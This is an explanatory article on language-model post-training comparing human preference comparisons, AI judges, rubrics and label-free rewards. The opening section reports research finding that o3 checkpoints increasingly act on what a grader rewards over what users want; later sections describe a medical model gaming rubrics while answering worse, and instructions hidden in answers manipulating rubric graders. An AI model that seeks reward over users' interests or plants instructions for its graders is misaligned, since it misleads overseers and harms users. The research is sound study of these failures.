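*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what users or developers want, then counted how often the model did what each party preferred.

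Suppose users want short answers, and a model gives them 80% of the time when told that the grader also likes short answers, but only 50% of the time when told that the grader likes long ones. The difference of 30 percentage points would measure how much the model's behaviour depends on what it is told the grader likes, and it would be zero for a model that followed only the users' wishes.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities. The checkpoints had received no safety training. Apollo Research reports that production reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking. OpenAI had earlier found that o3 and newer models also reasoned more about their own situation as this kind of training progressed.

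The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests that longer training should favour models that pay attention to the grader, because doing so reliably earns reward under almost any reward function. By that argument, RLHF could encourage reward-seeking too, since a reward model is also a grader. But the experiment studied a capabilities run and did not compare it with a run that used only human comparisons.

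Another possible explanation for differences between checkpoints from one run is that later checkpoints are more capable, so they may be better at acting on anything they have read, including documents about a grader. Testing cases where what the grader favours conflicts with what users want helps to separate the explanations, because a more capable model should also be better at working out what users want. A second run of similar length with a different kind of reward would be a more direct test.

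Reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and the gains lasted when people tried to undermine them. The behaviour a model learns at a given stage depends on what is rewarded, so one developer's results with reinforcement learning may not apply to another's training.

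The Gemini and o3 results can both be right because they concern different models and mostly different behaviour. A model can cheat on a coding task without reasoning about its grader. Gemini's SFT answers also came partly from teacher models. If reinforcement learning had shaped those teachers, SFT could have passed its effects on to Gemini before Gemini's own reinforcement learning began.

### How the order of stages distorts the credit

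Comparing a sequence of checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appears and whether a later stage removes it. It is a poor way to measure how much each stage contributed, partly because the size of a change depends on how common the behaviour already was, as with sycophancy.

Suppose a model goes through two stages, and each multiplies the odds of some behaviour by 9. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

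| Before training | After the first stage | After the second stage | First gain (points) | Second gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98.8% | 40 | 9 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 45% | 7 | 37 |

Each stage raises the logarithm of the odds by log 9 = 2.2 in both rows, so the two stages are equally strong. A researcher who compared percentage points would wrongly conclude that the first stage matters far more in the top row and the second in the bottom row.

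For KL-penalised training, the exact solution explains why. If the second stage starts from the model produced by the first, the final probabilities are

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r₁(y)/β₁) × exp(r₂(y)/β₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two stages. Reversing the stages gives the same result, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In that idealised case, order affects only how the credit appears to fall.

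In real training, however, the order of the stages does matter. SFT trains a model to match a fixed set of examples wherever it starts, while DPO changes the model relative to its starting point. This is why Liu and colleagues could erase an earlier political leaning with balanced SFT data but not with balanced comparisons. Using the same SFT data after the comparisons instead of before them would produce a different final model. Developers also tend to collect comparisons of outputs from models that have already been through SFT, so changing the SFT stage can change the comparison data.

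A later stage of training can also hide the effect of an earlier one. A reader of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* asked why the released o3 scored lower than the late checkpoint from its capabilities training. The reader tentatively suggested that safety training in between had either removed a drive towards reward or only masked it, and that more capabilities training would probably bring it back. Testing only the finished model would not distinguish these possibilities.

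To measure what preference comparisons add, a researcher could compare a base model with three versions of it, trained with SFT alone, preference training alone, and SFT followed by preference training. Suppose the base model scored 20 on some test, SFT alone and preference training alone each raised the score to 70, and using both raised it to 75. Preference training would then add 50 points to the base model but 5 points after SFT. The SFT examples would have to come from people or from models known to have had no preference training. Otherwise, the SFT-only model could have learned indirectly from human comparisons.

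## Could the same behaviour be had without human comparisons?

If a developer replaces human comparisons with another training signal and gets a model that behaves the same way, the comparisons were sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. This test works only if the replacement itself contains no human comparisons. Few replacements meet that condition, because most use a language model to judge or write answers, and developers had usually already trained that model on human feedback.

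### Comparisons made by AI models

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early method that replaced human comparisons with a language model's in training for harmlessness. Researchers wrote a list of principles, and the model used them to choose the less harmful of two answers. People still made the comparisons for helpfulness. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts the method among those that turned unstated ideas of quality into explicit criteria. People still decided what counted as harmful, but they did so by writing the principles once rather than by judging thousands of pairs of answers.

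GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, the dataset Bhatia and colleagues used to study opinions. Experiments with this dataset show how a model responds to GPT-4's preferences, which may differ from people's.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared UltraFeedback with four other datasets by running DPO on each with the same settings. One of the four, HelpSteer, contains people's ratings. Averaged over 14 tests, UltraFeedback raised a Llama model's score from 50.1 to 51.4 and a Qwen model's from 56.6 to 58.4. HelpSteer raised the Llama model's score to 50.4 and the Qwen model's to 57.0.

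These scores don't show that GPT-4 is the better judge. HelpSteer is the smaller dataset, and a language model rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse. Most of the 14 tests also have answer keys, so they measure little of what people prefer in open-ended writing. In both datasets, a separate reward model agreed with the labelled winner on only 70% to 80% of pairs.

### Pairs that nobody judged

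In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs without a judge. The Tülu 3 developers had collected answers, mostly from strong models, to 271,000 prompts and used GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write every chosen answer and one with 1.5 billion to write every rejected answer. DPO on these pairs matched the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's performance on 11 benchmarks, although the chosen answers came from a model no stronger than the one being trained.

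A pair can help even when both answers are worse than the model's own, because it shows which way to improve. The team showed this with bold headings. A Llama model used an average of 5.9 per answer. After it learned to imitate answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the labels brought the number down to 1.1.

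So the pairs showed the model which way to change but not how far. That does little harm if the difference between the answers is accuracy, but a model can easily go too far with length, formatting or agreement.

Geng and colleagues found smaller effects on general quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter one. Its average over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the result to reasoning. Training on pairs of answers ranked by the size of the model that wrote each one worked about as well as training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from a much stronger model.

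Human judgement may still have shaped the pairs through the models that wrote the answers. Both Qwen models had already been through instruction training, and the larger one may have learned more from it. The experiment shows that a developer can reproduce Tülu 3's benchmark scores without anyone judging the pairs. It is weaker evidence about stories, since the larger of two models doesn't necessarily write better ones.

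### A language-model judge or a reward model?

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, compared a language-model judge with RLHF and with verifiers. For open-ended requests, they trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and used an untrained copy of it as the judge. The RLHF runs used two public reward models with 8 billion parameters each.

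| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Athene reward model | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Judge comparing pairs of answers | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Judge scoring answers one at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |

The judge did best on hard prompts when it compared all the answers to a prompt with each other. When it scored each answer separately, as a reward model does, the policy trained on those scores did worse than Skywork's on two of the three tests. Much of the judge's advantage therefore came from making comparisons and from the extra computation they took. On creative writing, the Athene run scored highest, but its lead over the pairwise judge was within the margin of error.

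GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 marked these tests by comparing answers, so they may favour the same kinds of answers as the judge used in training. No person checked the results.

The judge's lead was larger in mathematics, but the comparison was less even. On problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, a judge trained for the task raised the policy's average score on competition problems from 35.2 to 43.4. The best reward model raised it to 36.1, and a rule-based verifier with the correct answers raised it to 35.7. But the judge had 32 billion parameters, against 7 or 8 billion for the reward models, and was trained on the policy's own answers, labelled by an even larger model. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge reached 38.8, so size doesn't explain the whole lead. On problems a program can check easily, the verifier did much better, reaching 39.6, and a trained judge given the same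 correct answers reached 40.9.

### Written criteria

A rubric is a list of written criteria, each with a weight w. A language model checks which ones an answer meets, and the usual reward is the weighted share:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Each s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reward against several others on two Qwen2.5 base models. Every reinforcement learning run used the same 10,000 prompts and the same algorithm. The table gives the average over five tests, two of which measure how well a model follows explicit instructions.

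| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Imitation of 10,000 answers | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitation of 100,000 answers | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Reward model trained on preferences | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Rubrics | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Programmed checks based on good answers | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Rubrics and the reward model nearly tied. At both sizes, the reward model did better on the open requests of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, while rubrics did better on the explicit instructions of IFEval. The programmed checks, which look for key terms from good answers and for features such as suitable length, beat both.

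Imitation produced most of the same behaviour. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers used for imitation, judged the rubrics and helped create the checks, and the closely related GPT-4.1-mini marked one of the tests. Some of these scores may therefore reflect resemblance to OpenAI's models.

Random rewards hardly helped on the open-ended tests, so the information in the reward mattered there. It apparently didn't matter in mathematics, where the 3-billion-parameter model's MATH score rose from 54.0 to 59.7 with random rewards and to 59.6 with the preference reward model. This adds to the doubt about whether Yin and colleagues' gain in mathematics came from preferences.

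Rubrics also worked about as well as comparisons when a single AI judge supplied both. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the prompts, algorithm and judge the same. After training, a Llama model averaged 39.9 on open-ended tests if the judge had compared its answers with GPT-4o's, and 40.1 if the judge had used rubrics. The scores for a Qwen model were 67.0 and 67.1. When the judge gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric, Llama averaged 35.8 and Qwen 63.0. Rubrics were ahead on creative writing, by 5 points for Llama and 1 for Qwen. GPT-4o marked all the tests, which may have favoured the models trained to beat its answers.

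A language model can write the rubrics too. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used one to turn documents into about 100,000 questions, each with an answer and around 11 criteria. Training on the rubrics gave an average score of 52.7 on seven tests, compared with 49.7 for training to imitate the answers. Most of the advantage came from health questions and explicit instructions. On writing, the scores were 38.2 and 37.1.

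### When a model meets the criteria and answers worse

Adding up scores across criteria lets a model make up for a serious omission with easy points. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of five minor tips. An answer with only the tips gets half the points, the same as an answer that only tells the patient to call an ambulance.

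*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this in training. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on other criteria, written by physicians and left out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

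Two language models then compared answers from before and after training, without seeing a rubric. In medicine, one chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and the other did so in 94%. In writing, both chose the trained model's answer almost every time. In science, one chose the trained model's answer in 99% of pairs and the other chose the untrained model's in 90%, which suggests that a single AI judge may be unreliable.

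Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the score on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also withheld a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

### Rewards that use no labels

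Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, used neither labels nor a judge. Their reward depends only on the shape of a model's reasoning. A program splits the reasoning into steps and groups similar steps together, ideally into activities such as planning, calculation and checking. It links two groups whenever a step in one directly follows a step in the other. The reward is

reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

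C measures how often two groups linked to the same third group are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups. Three groups in a chain have C = 0 and L = 4/3, which gives a reward of 0.43. Linking the two ends makes both C and L equal to 1 and raises the reward to 1.

This reward raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on WildBench, a set of requests from real users, from 29.9 to 40.3. DPO on preference labels raised it to only 30.3.

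DPO was probably a weak baseline here. The paper gives detailed settings for its own method but none for DPO. With a Llama model, DPO took the WildBench score from 21.9 to −19.1, which suggests that something went wrong in training. The reward was also not the only difference between the methods, since DPO learned from fixed pairs while the structural reward was applied to the model's own new answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on an AI judge's comparisons raised a larger Qwen3 model from 48.1 to 67.8 on WildBench, so comparisons can produce large gains on this test.

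GPT-4o graded the main results. When Wang and colleagues used two newer models as graders, the structural reward still scored higher than DPO, but its gain over the starting model fell from 10.4 points to between 4 and 5. Each result comes from one training run, and no people graded the answers.

The gains were largest in programming, from 14.7 to 30.1, and mathematics, from 16.4 to 27.7. The creative writing score rose from 51.0 to 57.1. The model's outputs also became 14% shorter. The reward ignored the final answer, so it contained no information about what readers like. It probably helped the model use abilities it already had. Human judgement had already played a part in Qwen3's previous training and in the researchers' choice of a structure that other studies had linked to correct reasoning.

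### What do human comparisons still add?

People can prefer one answer without being able to explain why, so comparisons can capture qualities missing from every written list of criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that criteria written in advance tend to describe a good answer and neglect possible faults. Its method adds criteria during training by comparing answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained models to write rubrics that gave higher scores to the reports people had preferred. These rubrics predicted new human choices better than general rubrics written by people, but were right only about 65% of the time.

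Taste in writing is still hard to put into criteria. A rubric-based judge in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) agreed with the annotators on 63.2% of the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench. That is about as accurate as the best scalar reward model in the benchmark's original study, and much less accurate than the best generative one.

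These tests treat human choices as the correct answers, which favours methods that learn from human choices. But a developer who stops using comparisons in training still needs a way to check an AI judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, checks judges by counting how often they give the higher score to the answer people preferred.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested human rubric scores against human comparisons. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising attorneys supplied about 1,500 rubric scores and about 1,500 comparisons. The comparisons matched the intended order of quality much more closely, averaging 0.908 against 0.150 for the rubric scores, on a scale where 1 is the intended order and 0 is no relation to it.

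The attorneys' two methods clearly disagreed, but the researchers had fixed the correct order in advance, so no independent group decided which method was right. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, also points out that the prompts made answers better or worse in every respect at once, which is easy to notice in a comparison. Real answers may cover different legal issues, and a rubric is designed to record which ones. The rubrics had not been validated on graded answers. The result is good evidence that comparisons can reveal overall quality that a particular rubric misses, but not that they would do better on ordinary legal work.

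The main argument for rubrics is that people can inspect and correct them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two answers' rubric scores show which one wins, whereas a comparison doesn't show which criteria either answer met. When the medical model deteriorated, the researchers could trace much of the problem to how the reward added up the criteria, and partly repair it without collecting new judgements. A reward model that had learned from comparisons to favour long lists of advice would have been harder to diagnose.

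Rubrics can also reduce some biases of AI judges. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges with a rubric gave long answers no advantage and did not favour their own model's answers, though the study used only one model from each of two families. But *SoK* reports that instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts on average. Rubrics written by an AI can also differ from those written by human experts. In *Rubricon* (2026), the best method's rubrics had an average correlation of only 0.43 with the experts' rubrics.

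Developers can use comparisons to find out what matters and rubrics to make it explicit. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians compared the answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time, close to the rate for InstructGPT's labellers. Physicians then revised a rubric for each question, and the project accepted each rubric only when a second physician agreed.
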